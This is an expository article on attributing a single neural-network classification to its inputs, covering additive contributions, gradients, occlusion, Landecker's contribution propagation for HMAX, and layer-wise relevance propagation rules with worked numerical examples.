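# Explaining single predictions of layered neural networks: contribution propagation and sparse codes

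## What explaining a single classification means

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of several classes. It usually computes a number, called the score, that determines the label. In a task with two classes, a positive score gives one label and a negative score gives the other. Explaining a single classification means working out how much each part of one input raised or lowered its score. This is hard with neural networks because the input passes through many layers of arithmetic, and the numbers in between have no obvious meaning to a person. Landecker (2014), in *Interpretable Machine Learning and Sparse Coding for Computer Vision*, cites a survey in which medical professionals distrusted machine-learning methods that came without explanations, even methods that diagnosed more accurately than physicians.

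Suppose a classifier separates pictures with faces from pictures without, and it correctly labels a photograph of a person in front of a bookcase "face", with a score of +4. Landecker uses a similar task to show that a classifier can give the correct label without detecting the face. In his example, every training picture with a face was taken indoors and every picture without one outdoors, so a classifier could do very well by detecting bookshelves and grass. The bookshelf is then a spurious cue, a pattern that predicts the label in the data set but has nothing to do with the intended task. To find out whether the classifier relied on the bookshelf in this photograph, one has to know which pixels the +4 came from.

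Explaining a single classification is different from describing the classifier's general rules. Landecker imagines a program that flags patients at high risk of hypertension. Its general rules might be to look for high blood pressure, a history of kidney disease and a history of smoking. An explanation of one case would be that the program flagged patient 0589 mostly because the patient smokes and has blood pressure above 160 over 100, and to a lesser degree because the patient is over 65. A doctor seeing patient 0589 needs the explanation of that case. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar point about prototypes, which are artificial inputs that maximize the score for a class. A prototype may help someone check the model as a whole, but it is of little use for seeing what raised or lowered the score of a given example near the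 boundary between two classes.

The models are hierarchical networks, which means that their nodes are arranged in layers and each node computes its value from nodes in the layer below. The term does not imply that the classes form a tree, and there may be only two of them. Classes do form a tree in a program that first chooses "animal", then "dog", then "dalmatian".

### Additive classifiers and contributions

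For one family of classifiers the question has a simple answer. An additive classifier computes its score as a sum in which each term depends on a single input:

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ) + b

Here x₁ to xₙ are the inputs, b is a constant, and the sign of f(x) gives the label. Poulin and colleagues (2006), whose work Landecker builds on, call fᵢ(xᵢ) the contribution of input i. Positive contributions push the score towards one class and negative ones push it towards the other. The contributions and b add up to exactly the score. Linear support vector machines are additive because they classify by a weighted sum of the inputs. Naive Bayes multiplies probabilities, so it becomes additive when we take logarithms.

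Landecker, Thomure and colleagues (2013), in *Interpreting Individual Classifications of Hierarchical Networks*, use the small example f(x) = 2x₁ + 2x₂ to compare the contributions with the gradient, the list of rates at which the score changes with each input.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Score | Gradient | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −1) | 6 − 2 = 4 | (2, 2) | (6, −2) |
| (−1, 3) | −2 + 6 = 4 | (2, 2) | (−2, 6) |

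Both inputs score 4. In the first, x₁ makes the score positive and x₂ lowers it, and in the second the roles are reversed. The contributions show this difference, but the gradient does not, because it is the same in both rows.

Two arguments suggest that fᵢ(xᵢ) is the right answer and not merely a convenient one. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) starts from three requirements: roughly, that the parts add up to the whole, that inputs without influence get nothing, and that the explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations. On a linear model, any method that meets all three must return each input multiplied by its gradient, which equals its contribution. Samek and colleagues arrive at fᵢ(xᵢ) from game theory. Shapley values, which divide a joint payoff among players according to what each adds to every possible group of the others, reduce to fᵢ(xᵢ) when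 the model is additive.

The game-theoretic result treats a missing input as zero, and strictly it also needs each fᵢ(0) to be zero. Otherwise one could add 5 to f₁ and subtract 5 from f₂, which would change the contributions but leave every score the same. A contribution is therefore relative to some reference value. A blood pressure of 160 contributes a great deal when measured from zero, but no living patient has a blood pressure of zero, and a doctor would rather measure from a healthy reading. Images have the same problem. In a linear classifier on raw pixels, a black pixel has the value 0 and so contributes nothing, even if its blackness looks important to a viewer.

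### What the gradient is good for

The gradient is the right quantity for someone who wants to change the score. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with two investments, x₁ and x₂, which grow in ten years to a capital of C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if an investor has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, then 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars came from the first and only 10,000 from the second.

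*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of networks in geoscience, points out that a gradient is measured in units of output per unit of input, while a contribution is measured in units of output. Multiplying the gradient by the input corrects the units, and for a linear classifier it gives the exact contribution. For nonlinear functions the result can be badly wrong. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) repeats a standard example, F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x grows from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient times input is also 0, although moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output by 1. Because F has only one input, it is trivially additive, and the contribution of x is 1.

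The flaw also appears in practice, in a regression example from *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024). The plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, both gave variables with a linear effect values close to one throughout. These values are a fair description of the slope, but they don't show how much a variable contributed in any one example.

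### Altering the input many times

Some methods alter the inputs and recompute the score to infer which inputs mattered, without examining the inside of the classifier. The versions that Landecker reviews hold an input xᵢ at its actual value, vary all the other inputs over their possible values, and average the results. If the outcome stays positive almost regardless of the other inputs, xᵢ was important.

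There are too many combinations of inputs to try them all. For each of 20 yes-or-no inputs, the other 19 have 2¹⁹, or 524,288, possible settings, and each further input doubles that number. The 2013 network took images of 256 × 256 pixels. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, the number of settings would have almost 20,000 digits. In practice one draws a sample, and Landecker's main complaint is that the explanation then depends partly on how good the sample is.

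Some variants need less computation. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the score falls. It needs only the model's outputs, so it works even on a commercial model behind a web server. Speed is a weaker objection to it than it once was. Ancona and colleagues mention a perturbation method that could take hours for a single image, whereas Samek and colleagues measured 2.4 occlusion explanations per second on VGG-16, a standard image network. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score backward through the network, produced 204.1 per second. But they used patches of 32 × 32 pixels for occlusion, and a finer map takes much more computation. Patch size also affects the result. In one picture that Ancona and colleagues tested, the explanation highlighted the main subject only when the patches were large. Removing parts one at a time also fails when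 two parts of an image each suffice for the score, because covering either one changes nothing and both look unimportant.

### Where contributions stop

Contributions avoid the sampling, but they apply only to the additive classifier's input, which is seldom the image itself. The network of Landecker and colleagues alternates between layers that compare small regions with stored patterns and layers that keep only the largest result from a group. The last layer holds one number per pattern, which measures the pattern's best match anywhere in the image at any scale. A linear support vector machine then computes a weighted sum of these numbers.

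So we can say exactly how much each pattern contributed to the score, but not where in the picture the pattern was, because taking the maximum discarded its position. This is little help to someone who wants to know whether the person's face or necktie produced the label "face". We can't apply the definition directly to the pixels either, because the score is no longer a sum of terms that each involve one pixel. For example, if the score is x₁ × x₂, the input (2, 3) gives 6, and no part of the 6 belongs to x₁ alone.

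The explanation can continue from here in two ways. One is to divide each feature's contribution among the nodes that feed it, and to repeat this layer by layer until the whole score is distributed over the pixels. Contribution propagation and layer-wise relevance propagation do this. The other is to stop at the features and make sure a person can understand them.

Sparse coding is the main tool for the second. It approximates a piece of data x as a combination of a few standard pieces, x ≈ Φz. The matrix Φ is the dictionary, and each of its columns is an atom. The vector z is the sparse code, a list of mostly zero coefficients that gives the amount of each atom in x. The reconstruction error is the difference x − Φz. In Landecker's image experiments, x is a patch of 20 × 20 pixels, or 400 numbers, and the dictionary has 1,000 atoms, of which a patch may use at most 200. If an additive classifier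 takes z as its input, an atom with a coefficient of zero normally contributes nothing, so the list of contributions is short, and one can print each atom on it as a small picture. The data can also be the activations of a layer inside a network. The network still computes its score from x rather than Φz, so part of the score may depend on the reconstruction error, which no atom accounts for.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

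An explanation, whether a coloured image or a list of atoms, may convince people and still be wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did, from plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. Landecker calls a faithful method "trustworthy", meaning that the logic in its explanations is not made up.

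According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), researchers usually measure plausibility by comparing an explanation with passages that people have marked as important, or by asking people directly. Neither is a good test of faithfulness. If the face classifier relies on bookshelves, the faithful explanation highlights the bookshelves and looks like a mistake. Ancona and colleagues warn against judging methods by eye, since viewers favour the ones that match their expectations. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, counts utility as a third quality, meaning whether the explanation helps people achieve their goals, and argues that no single measure is enough for all tasks.

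Faithfulness is much harder to measure. Samek and colleagues observe that researchers generally cannot collect true explanations to compare against, because an expert would first have to understand how the network reaches its results. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will find a strictly faithful explanation, so they propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular model or region of inputs.

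The evidence is therefore indirect. Researchers can prove that a method has some property for every input, for instance that the contributions always sum to the score, but a method with that property can still put the contributions in the wrong places. They can also build a task in which they know the right explanation beforehand, but they must then argue that the result carries over to ordinary trained networks. On an ordinary network, they can remove the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest and see whether the score drops. Jacovi and Goldberg trace this test to the assumption, which they do not necessarily endorse, that the parts of an input contribute independently. Researchers can also replace the trained weights with random ones. If the explanation hardly changes, it cannot depend much on what the network learned.

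Finally, case reports and user studies can show whether explanations are useful, but Jacovi and Goldberg deny that such studies measure faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking explanations and would make better decisions with the system than without it, even though the highlighted words had no connection with how the model reached its answer.

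## Contribution propagation

Landecker and colleagues proposed contribution propagation in 2013. The method divides the contributions of a network's features one layer at a time, down to the pixels. Landecker rederived it in his 2014 thesis for a wider class of networks and with fewer limits on how a contribution may be divided.

### The HMAX network

Landecker and colleagues worked with HMAX ("Hierarchical Model and X"), a model of object recognition that neuroscientists published in 1999. It was meant to account for certain neurons in the visual cortex of macaques, which respond to one particular object and continue to do so when the object moves or changes size.

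In HMAX, S layers compare regions with stored patterns, and C layers take maxima. The letters stand for simple and complex cells, and *Complex cells decrease errors for the Müller-Lyer illusion*, a study of an optical illusion in HMAX, traces both operations to recordings from single cells in cat visual cortex. The S layers make the network selective, and the C layers make it tolerant of changes in position and size. A C node that summed its inputs would be less useful, because several weak matches could produce the same total as one good match.

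The 2013 version follows the network that Serre, Oliva and Poggio described in *A feedforward architecture accounts for rapid categorization* (2007). It takes a greyscale image as input and has four layers.

| Layer | What each node computes | Output |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Match between 11 × 11 pixels and an edge pattern, at one of 8 orientations, 2 phases and 4 scales | 64 maps of 128 × 128 |
| C1 | Largest of 50 S1 values (5 × 5 positions, 2 phases) | 32 maps of 64 × 64 |
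| S2 | Match between 392 C1 values (7 × 7 positions, 8 orientations) and a stored pattern | One map of 32 × 32 per pattern and scale |
| C2 | Largest of 4,096 S2 values (all positions and scales) for one stored pattern | One number per pattern |

The two phases are versions of the same edge pattern with the light and dark stripes shifted. To get the S2 patterns, the researchers run the first two layers on regions of the training images and store the resulting C1 values. A linear support vector machine uses the C2 values as features.

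Every S node measures its match with a radial basis function:

V = exp(−β[(U₁ − P₁)² + … + (Uₙ − Pₙ)²])

U₁ to Uₙ are the node's inputs and P₁ to Pₙ are the entries of the stored pattern. The value is 1 when the inputs equal the pattern and falls towards 0 as they move away from it. The constant β sets how fast the value falls. Landecker and colleagues used β = 1 in S1 and β = 5 in S2.

### Passing the score down

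The nodes that feed a node are its children, and the nodes that it feeds are its parents, so parents lie closer to the output. A node contributes to the score if it contributes to its parents and its parents contribute to the score. Written as a formula, this is:

C(U) = Σ C(U→V) · C(V), summed over all parents V of U

Here C(V) is the contribution of V to the score, and C(U→V) is the share of that contribution which V passes to its child U. The calculation starts at the classifier node Y, whose contribution is the whole score, so C(Y) = Y. It then moves down one layer at a time, so that the contributions of all of a node's parents are known before its own is calculated. It uses the node values from when the network classified the image, and it doesn't change the classification.

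A propagation rule is the formula that sets the shares for one type of node. If the shares that each node gives its children sum to 1, each node passes on exactly what it received, and the contributions in every layer sum to the score. This property is called conservation. A rule that gave all children equal shares would satisfy it without using the children's values.

A node with more parents can receive more contributions. In one of Landecker's networks, each S2 node covers 5 × 5 positions of C1, and the S2 nodes are centred on every other position, so one C1 node can have nine parents while its neighbour has four. The explanations look blotchy as a result, but the blotches correctly reflect that the node with nine parents affects the score through more routes.

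### Rules for three kinds of node

An additive node computes V = f₁(U₁) + … + fₙ(Uₙ). For these nodes Landecker uses the rule

C(Uᵢ→V) = fᵢ(Uᵢ) / V

Landecker derives the formula for the share from the top layer of the network. A feature Zᵢ has only one parent, the classifier Y, so its contribution is its share multiplied by Y. We know that this contribution should be fᵢ(Zᵢ), so the share must be fᵢ(Zᵢ)/Y. The same formula does not follow from this argument below the top layer, and conservation alone would allow many others. Landecker applies it at every layer and proves that it gives each input the correct contribution in a network of purely linear nodes.

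The linear support vector machine is an additive node, although its usual formula hides this. It compares the features with certain training examples, the support vectors, and adds up the results:

Y = Σₛ αₛ (Z · Zˢ) + b

Zˢ is the feature vector of support vector s, αₛ is its learned coefficient, and the dot product Z · Zˢ multiplies matching entries and sums the products. Collecting the terms that involve feature i gives its contribution, Zᵢ · Σₛ αₛZᵢˢ, which is the feature multiplied by a fixed weight. The constant b belongs to no feature, so if the score is 4 and b is 1, the features account for only 3. Landecker and colleagues trained without a constant to make the explanations easier to display, and they write that the method also works with one.

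A maximum is not additive, because which child sets it depends on the values of all the others. Once the largest child is known, though, the maximum can be written as a weighted sum, with weight 1 on that child and 0 on the rest. The additive rule then gives the largest child a share of 1 and the others nothing. If r children tie for the largest value, each receives 1/r, though Landecker reports that ties almost never happen.

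In HMAX, this rule recovers the position of a pattern, which the C2 layer discards. A C2 node outputs only the best of 4,096 matches, but we can assign its whole contribution to the S2 node that supplied that match. However, matches only slightly weaker than the best receive no contribution. If an image contains the same corner twice, with matches of 0.90 and 0.89, the first corner receives the whole contribution, even though erasing it would hardly change the score.

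A radial basis node is harder, because the exponential of a sum is a product. With two inputs,

V = exp(−β(U₁ − P₁)²) · exp(−β(U₂ − P₂)²)

Each factor is 1 for an input that matches the pattern exactly and smaller for one that does not. Landecker and colleagues wanted inputs close to the pattern to receive larger shares, so they took each input's factor and divided it by the sum of all the factors:

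C(Uᵢ→V) = exp(−β(Uᵢ − Pᵢ)²) / Σₖ exp(−β(Uₖ − Pₖ)²)

These rules make it possible to trace a contribution from the score down to the pixels. Suppose one stored pattern contributes +0.5 to the score. Its C2 node passes the 0.5 to the winning S2 node, and the radial basis rule divides it among the 392 C1 nodes below, an average of about 0.0013 each. Each C1 node passes its amount to the winner among its 50 S1 nodes, and that winning node divides it among the 121 pixels it covers. A pixel's final contribution is the sum of what it receives from all the stored patterns, including those that lowered the score.

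### Shares below 0 and above 1

The 2013 paper requires every share to lie between 0 and 1, and interprets a share as the fraction of the parent's value that is due to the child. The rules for maxima and radial basis nodes meet this requirement. The thesis drops it for additive nodes, whose terms can have opposite signs. If V = 2x₁ − x₂ and the input is (3, 1), then V = 6 − 1 = 5, and the shares are 6/5 for x₁ and −1/5 for x₂, which still sum to 1. The second share is negative because x₂ lowered V.

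When all shares lie between 0 and 1, a contribution cannot change sign as it passes down through the layers, so every negative contribution in the 2013 network starts at the support vector machine. If a feature raised the score, every pixel that receives part of its contribution receives a positive part, even if that pixel made the match worse.

A small network shows how the thesis's rule handles opposing signs. It has two inputs, two nodes in the middle and one output:

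V₁ = 2x₁ − x₂
V₂ = x₁ + x₂
Y = V₁ − V₂

For the input x = (3, 1), the middle nodes have the values V₁ = 5 and V₂ = 4, and the score is Y = 1, so the contribution of Y is 1. The shares of the middle nodes are 5/1 = 5 and −4/1 = −4, so C(V₁) = 5 and C(V₂) = −4. The next step divides these two contributions between the inputs.

| | From V₁ (contribution 5) | From V₂ (contribution −4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
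| x₁ | 6/5 × 5 = 6 | 3/4 × (−4) = −3 | 3 |
| x₂ | −1/5 × 5 = −1 | 1/4 × (−4) = −1 | −2 |

Because the network is linear, we can check the result by substituting the first two formulas into the third, which gives Y = (2x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂) = x₁ − 2x₂. This is an additive classifier, and for the input (3, 1) its contributions are 3 and −2.

Now suppose we kept all shares between 0 and 1 by making them proportional to the absolute value of each term. The shares of V₁ would be 6/7 and 1/7, and those of V₂ would stay at 3/4 and 1/4. The inputs would then receive 9/7 and −2/7, or about 1.29 and −0.29. These also sum to the score of 1, so conservation holds, but they badly understate the size of the inputs' opposite effects.

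### Dividing by values near zero

The additive rule divides by the parent's value, which can be zero. In the network above, the input (1, 2) gives V₁ = 2 − 2 = 0, so the shares of V₁ become 2/0 and −2/0. The contributions of x₁ and x₂ to the output are still well defined. They are 1 and −4, since Y = x₁ − 2x₂ = −3.

Node values close to zero produce very large shares, but this causes no problem in a linear network. For the input (1, 1.99), V₁ is 0.01 and its shares are 200 and −199. But V₁ contributes only 0.01 to the score, so it passes down 2 and −1.99. In general, a linear node contributes a fixed multiple of its value, a · V. A child with value U and weight w then receives (wU/V) · aV = awU. V cancels, so one can calculate the contributions without dividing.

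The cancellation fails when a node near zero still has a large contribution. In the example V = x₁ − x₂ and Y = V + 1, both nodes are additive by Landecker's definition. The table shows what the rule gives for two nearly identical inputs.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | V | Score Y | Contribution of x₁ | Contribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1.99) | 0.01 | 1.01 | 202 | −201 |
| (2, 2.01) | −0.01 | 0.99 | −198 | 199 |

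The score barely changes between the rows, but each contribution changes sign and is about 200 times as large as the score. Both rows sum to the score, apart from rounding, so a conservation check would not detect the problem. A sensible answer for the first row would be 2 for x₁, −1.99 for x₂ and 1 for the constant. The problem arises from forcing the two inputs to account for the constant as well.

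Landecker acknowledges that division by zero is a shortcoming of the method in its most general form, and his theorems assume that no node has the value zero. He offers remedies for two kinds of network. One is a simplified relative of HMAX in which the S nodes compute weighted sums instead of radial basis functions. Once we know which child won each maximum for a given input, the network is linear for that input and all the denominators cancel. To find a pixel's contribution, one multiplies the weights along each route from the pixel to the output that passes only through winners, adds up the products, and multiplies the total by the pixel's value.

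For example, let Y = 2 · max(x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂). For the input (3, 1), the first sum is larger, with a value of 4, so Y = 8. The total weights are 2 and 2, and the contributions are 6 and 2. For the input (3, −1), the second sum is larger, the total weights are 2 and −2, and the contributions are again 6 and 2.

Except at ties, these total weights are the gradient of the score, so on this kind of network contribution propagation gives the same result as multiplying the gradient by the input. That multiplication failed on the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) because of the constants in the function. This network has no such constants, so the products always sum to the score.

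HMAX doesn't need this fix, because the rule for maxima doesn't divide by the node's value, and the denominator of the radial basis rule is a sum of exponentials, which is always positive.

### What the radial basis rule gets wrong

Landecker and colleagues designed the radial basis rule as an approximation that avoids division by zero; it does not follow from the additive rule. Its shares sum to 1, so conservation holds. But suppose a node with β = 1 has two inputs, and the first matches the pattern exactly while the second is off by 1. The factors are exp(0) = 1 and exp(−1) = 0.37, so the shares are 1/1.37 = 0.73 and 0.37/1.37 = 0.27. The value of the node is 1 × 0.37 = 0.37. If the second input had also matched, the value would have been 1. The second input is the only reason the node is below its maximum, yet it receives 27 percent of the credit.

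With many inputs the shares become almost equal, and we can calculate how close they come in S2 from the settings of the 2013 network. Each S2 node has 392 inputs, and the network scales both the inputs and the stored pattern to length 1. None of these numbers is negative, so the squared deviations sum to at most 2, or about 0.005 per input on average. With β = 5, the average factor is then at least 0.97, and the 392 factors sum to at least 382. No single factor exceeds 1, so no input can receive a share above 1/382. Even an input that matches the stored pattern perfectly therefore receives less than 3 percent more than an equal share of 1/392.

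An input can receive well below the equal share if it differs greatly from the pattern, but only a few inputs can do so at once. In this layer, the rule therefore comes close to dividing the contribution equally, regardless of the children's values. A C1 node that detects no edge where the pattern has none receives as much as one that detects the pattern's strongest edge. The explanation's information about position comes mainly from the maxima, which select the region that matched. Within that region, the S2 step gives little information about which parts made the match good.

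Applying the additive rule to a radial basis node instead can credit the wrong inputs. The node is equivalent to two additive nodes in a row, the first computing W = −β Σ (Uᵢ − Pᵢ)² and the second computing V = exp(W). The second node's only child receives a share of 1, and each input to the first receives its squared deviation divided by the sum of the squared deviations. In the example with deviations 0 and 1, the mismatched input would receive the entire share, so if V raised the score, all the credit would go to the one input that had lowered V. If both inputs matched exactly, W would be zero and the shares would be undefined.

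The two rules give different results because they start from different reference values. The additive rule measures W from zero, and W is zero when the match is perfect, so only departures from the pattern count. The approximation gives more credit to inputs closer to the pattern, which is nearer to what someone looking at the image wants to know, but it cannot show that an input made the match worse. Landecker states that his guarantees do not cover the radial basis rule, and he relies on tests with simple drawn shapes to argue that its explanations can still be trusted.

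## Layer-wise relevance propagation and later propagation rules

Landecker's additive rule suits convolutional networks, which became the standard image classifiers in the 2010s. These networks have no radial basis nodes, and almost every node computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a simple activation function such as ReLU. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) builds a method around essentially the same rule, naming it layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and calling contributions "relevance". *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) credits Landecker and colleagues with proposing the propagation approach for hierarchical networks, and Bach and colleagues with introducing it for deep convolutional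 ones.

Bach and colleagues define LRP as any backward propagation that obeys conservation, so many formulas qualify, including bad ones. Their counterexample splits a linear classifier's score among the inputs in proportion to the absolute size of each input's term, like the absolute-value shares in the previous section. Every input's contribution then has the same sign as the score.

The method needs no special training. Bach and colleagues applied it to a 15-layer network that classifies images into 1,000 categories and came already trained with the Caffe software package.

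### The basic rule

Suppose a node V has inputs U₁ to Uₙ with weights w₁ to wₙ. Write zᵢ = wᵢUᵢ for the term of input i, and z = z₁ + … + zₙ + b for the total, so that V = g(z), where g is the activation function. The basic rule is

C(Uᵢ→V) = zᵢ / z

The function g does not appear in the formula. Because g has one input and one output, the whole contribution of V passes through g to z, and the rule only has to divide that contribution among the terms. The rule therefore works even for activation functions that have no derivative.

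The bias keeps its own share, b/z. This solves a problem from the previous section, where the network V = x₁ − x₂, Y = V + 1 gave x₁ a contribution of 202 for the input (2, 1.99). With the basic rule, the bias of Y keeps 1 and V receives only 0.01. V then passes 2 to x₁ and −1.99 to x₂, which is sensible. However, the inputs' contributions no longer sum to the score. Bach and colleagues allow the bias's share to be spread over the inputs to restore the sum, but in this network that would again give x₁ a contribution of 202.

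For layers that keep only the largest value in a group, Bach and colleagues assign the whole contribution to that value, as Landecker did. Montavon and colleagues prefer to divide the contribution in proportion to the values. Two corners with matches of 0.90 and 0.89 would then receive almost equal amounts, and a slight change in the image could not move the whole contribution from one to the other. This works for small groups, but a C2 node in HMAX takes the largest of 4,096 matches, and proportional division could assign most of its contribution to regions that had no effect on its value.

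### When the basic rule equals gradient times input

In a ReLU network without biases, the basic rule gives exactly the gradient multiplied by the input. To see why, write the contribution of each node as its value times some factor, C(V) = V · c. At the output the contribution is the score itself, so c = 1. The basic rule then gives the child Uᵢ

Uᵢ · wᵢ · (V/z) · c

from this parent. For a ReLU node, V/z is 1 if z is positive and 0 if z is negative, and the derivative of ReLU has the same two values. The factor c therefore changes from layer to layer just as the gradient does under the chain rule, and at the pixels it is the gradient.

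Without biases, the basic rule equals gradient times input, and the products sum to the score, as in Landecker's simplified relative of HMAX. With biases, the rule still equals gradient times input if each bias's share of the relevance isn't redistributed to the inputs, but the products then sum to the score minus the biases' total share.

The equality does not hold for other activation functions. If a node computes tanh(z) and z = 2, its value V is 0.96, so V/z is 0.48, while the derivative is only 0.07. V/z is the average slope between 0 and z, so the basic rule still passes a contribution through a node whose output has levelled off, whereas the gradient passes almost nothing.

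For the usual ReLU networks, though, the basic rule has the same weaknesses as the gradient. Samek and colleagues fed VGG-16 successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell. The score for "barbell" changed slowly from frame to frame, but its gradient changed abruptly, an effect called gradient shattering. The gradient of a ReLU network is constant within each region of input space and jumps at the borders, and in the worst case the number of jumps grows exponentially with depth.

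### Changing the shares

Most of the other rules for convolutional networks change the shares so that weak or cancelling terms matter less. The table leaves out the biases. A superscript plus sets negative numbers to zero, and a superscript minus sets positive numbers to zero.

| Rule | Share of input i | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | zᵢ / Σzₖ | Follow each term's part in the sum |
| Epsilon | zᵢ / (Σzₖ ± ε), with the sign of Σzₖ | Avoid division by values near zero |
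| Gamma | (zᵢ + γzᵢ⁺) / Σ(zₖ + γzₖ⁺) | Damp cancelling terms |
| Alpha-beta | α · zᵢ⁺/Σzₖ⁺ − β · zᵢ⁻/Σzₖ⁻, with α − β = 1 | Set the weight of opposing evidence by hand |
| Positive-only | zᵢ⁺ / Σzₖ⁺ | Ignore opposing evidence |
| Pixel layer | (wᵢxᵢ − lwᵢ⁺ − hwᵢ⁻) / the sum of these terms | Let dark pixels receive contributions |

Bach and colleagues introduced the epsilon rule because shares can grow without limit when z is small. This does little harm in a ReLU network, for the same reason as in a linear one. It can do more harm at a sigmoid node, whose value is about 0.5 when z is near zero. If the node's terms are 1 and −0.999, then z is 0.001 and the shares are 1,000 and −999. With ε = 0.1, the shares shrink to about 9.9 and −9.9, but their sum falls from 1 to about 0.01, so the node loses 99 percent of its contribution.

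In ReLU networks, the main effect of the epsilon rule is to filter out many faint contributions, which makes the explanation sparser. With ε = 0.1, a node with z = 10 passes on 99 percent of its contribution, and a node with z = 0.1 passes on half.

The gamma rule deals with large terms that nearly cancel. If a node's terms are 100 and −99, the basic rule gives them shares of 100 and −99, and a small change in either term changes these shares drastically. With γ = 1, the positive term counts double, and the shares become 200/101 and −99/101, or about 1.98 and −0.98, which still sum to 1. Setting γ to 0 gives the basic rule, and as γ grows, the shares approach those of the positive-only rule. Samek and colleagues show that in a ReLU network the gamma rule amounts to a smoothed version of the chain rule, biased towards positive values.

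The alpha-beta rule treats the positive and negative terms as separate groups. Bach and colleagues write it with a plus sign and the condition α + β = 1, while Montavon and colleagues use the form in the table, which reverses the sign of β. This matters when copying settings between papers. Bach and colleagues mention α = β = ½, which in their form gives credit to inputs that lowered the node's value. The common setting α = 2, β = 1 in Montavon and colleagues' form gives those inputs negative shares. Montavon and colleagues report that this setting worked well on CaffeNet, while α = 1, β = 0 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. The second setting is the positive-only rule. Deep Taylor decomposition, a framework for deriving propagation rules from local linear approximations, yields the same rule for ReLU layers.

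The pixel-layer rule is used at the bottom of the network, and its constants l and h are the lowest and highest values a pixel can take. Suppose pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a node has weights 2 and −1 on two pixels with values 1 and 0. Under the basic rule, the white pixel receives all the relevance because the black pixel's term is zero. Under the pixel-layer rule, the terms are 2 and 1, so the black pixel receives a third. It receives this share for being dark, since a white pixel in its place would have lowered the node's value by 1. In effect, the rule compares each pixel with its own reference value, which is the pixel value that makes the node's value lowest.

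For inputs that can take any real value, Montavon and colleagues list another rule, with shares wᵢ²/Σwₖ². These shares depend only on the weights, so a node's shares stay the same whatever the input values are. The results for two different inputs can differ only because of the contributions arriving from the layer above.

### Three rules on the same hidden layer

The small network from the previous section shows how much the choice of rule matters. It has V₁ = 2x₁ − x₂, V₂ = x₁ + x₂ and Y = V₁ − V₂. For the input (3, 1), the hidden nodes contribute 5 and −4 to a score of 1. The table shows the results of applying three different rules to the hidden layer with those two contributions fixed.

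| | Basic | Positive-only | Epsilon, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, from V₁ | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| x₁, from V₂ | −3 | −3 | −2.40 |
| **x₁, total** | **3** | **2** | **2.60** |
| x₂, from V₁ | −1 | 0 | −0.83 |
| x₂, from V₂ | −1 | −1 | −0.80 |
| **x₂, total** | **−2** | **−1** | **−1.63** |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |

The basic rule is correct here, since the network reduces to Y = x₁ − 2x₂. The positive-only rule assigns all of V₁'s contribution to x₁ because x₂ lowered V₁. Its total for x₂ is half the true value. The gamma rule with γ = 1 gives values between those of the other two rules, about 2.45 for x₁ and −1.45 for x₂.

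The epsilon rule loses 0.83 of V₁'s 5 and −0.80 of V₂'s −4. These losses nearly cancel because the hidden nodes have opposite signs, so the sum at the bottom is only 0.03 below the score. That small difference is a poor measure of how much the rule discarded along the way.

The alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 has a different problem. It works for V₁, which passes 10 to x₁ and −5 to x₂. But V₂ has no negative terms, so its β part is 0/0. If a program treats this as zero, V₂ passes on −8 instead of −4. The inputs x₁ and x₂ then receive totals of 4 and −7, which sum to −3, although the network's score is 1.

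### Why practice mixes the rules

In a linear network, any departure from the basic rule introduces error. The argument for the other rules is that gradients in deep networks are noisy, and the noise grows with each layer that the contributions pass through. Samek and colleagues therefore recommend the gamma rule for the lower convolutional layers and the basic or epsilon rule for other layers. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses a similar scheme for networks that classify tissue images, with the epsilon rule (epsilon = 1) on the fully connected layer at the top and the alpha-beta rule on the convolutional layers below.

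Montavon and colleagues observe that LRP tends to spread contributions over too many nodes in fully connected layers, where every node feeds every node in the next layer. They advise building networks with few such layers and training them with biases that are zero or negative. This advice is of little use to someone who has to explain an existing network, but it shows how much the quality of an explanation depends on the network's architecture.

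If the usual rules give unsatisfactory pictures, Montavon and colleagues suggest trying others and keeping the ones for which the score falls fastest when the highest-ranked pixels are removed. This is a reasonable way to tune the method, but a good result on the same removal test afterwards is weaker evidence for it, because the rules were chosen partly using that test.

### Reference inputs and paths

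DeepLIFT and integrated gradients explain the difference between the score for an input and the score for a chosen reference input, such as a black image. Both avoid a failure of gradient times input, which assigns zero contribution to x = 2 in the function F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) because the function is flat there.

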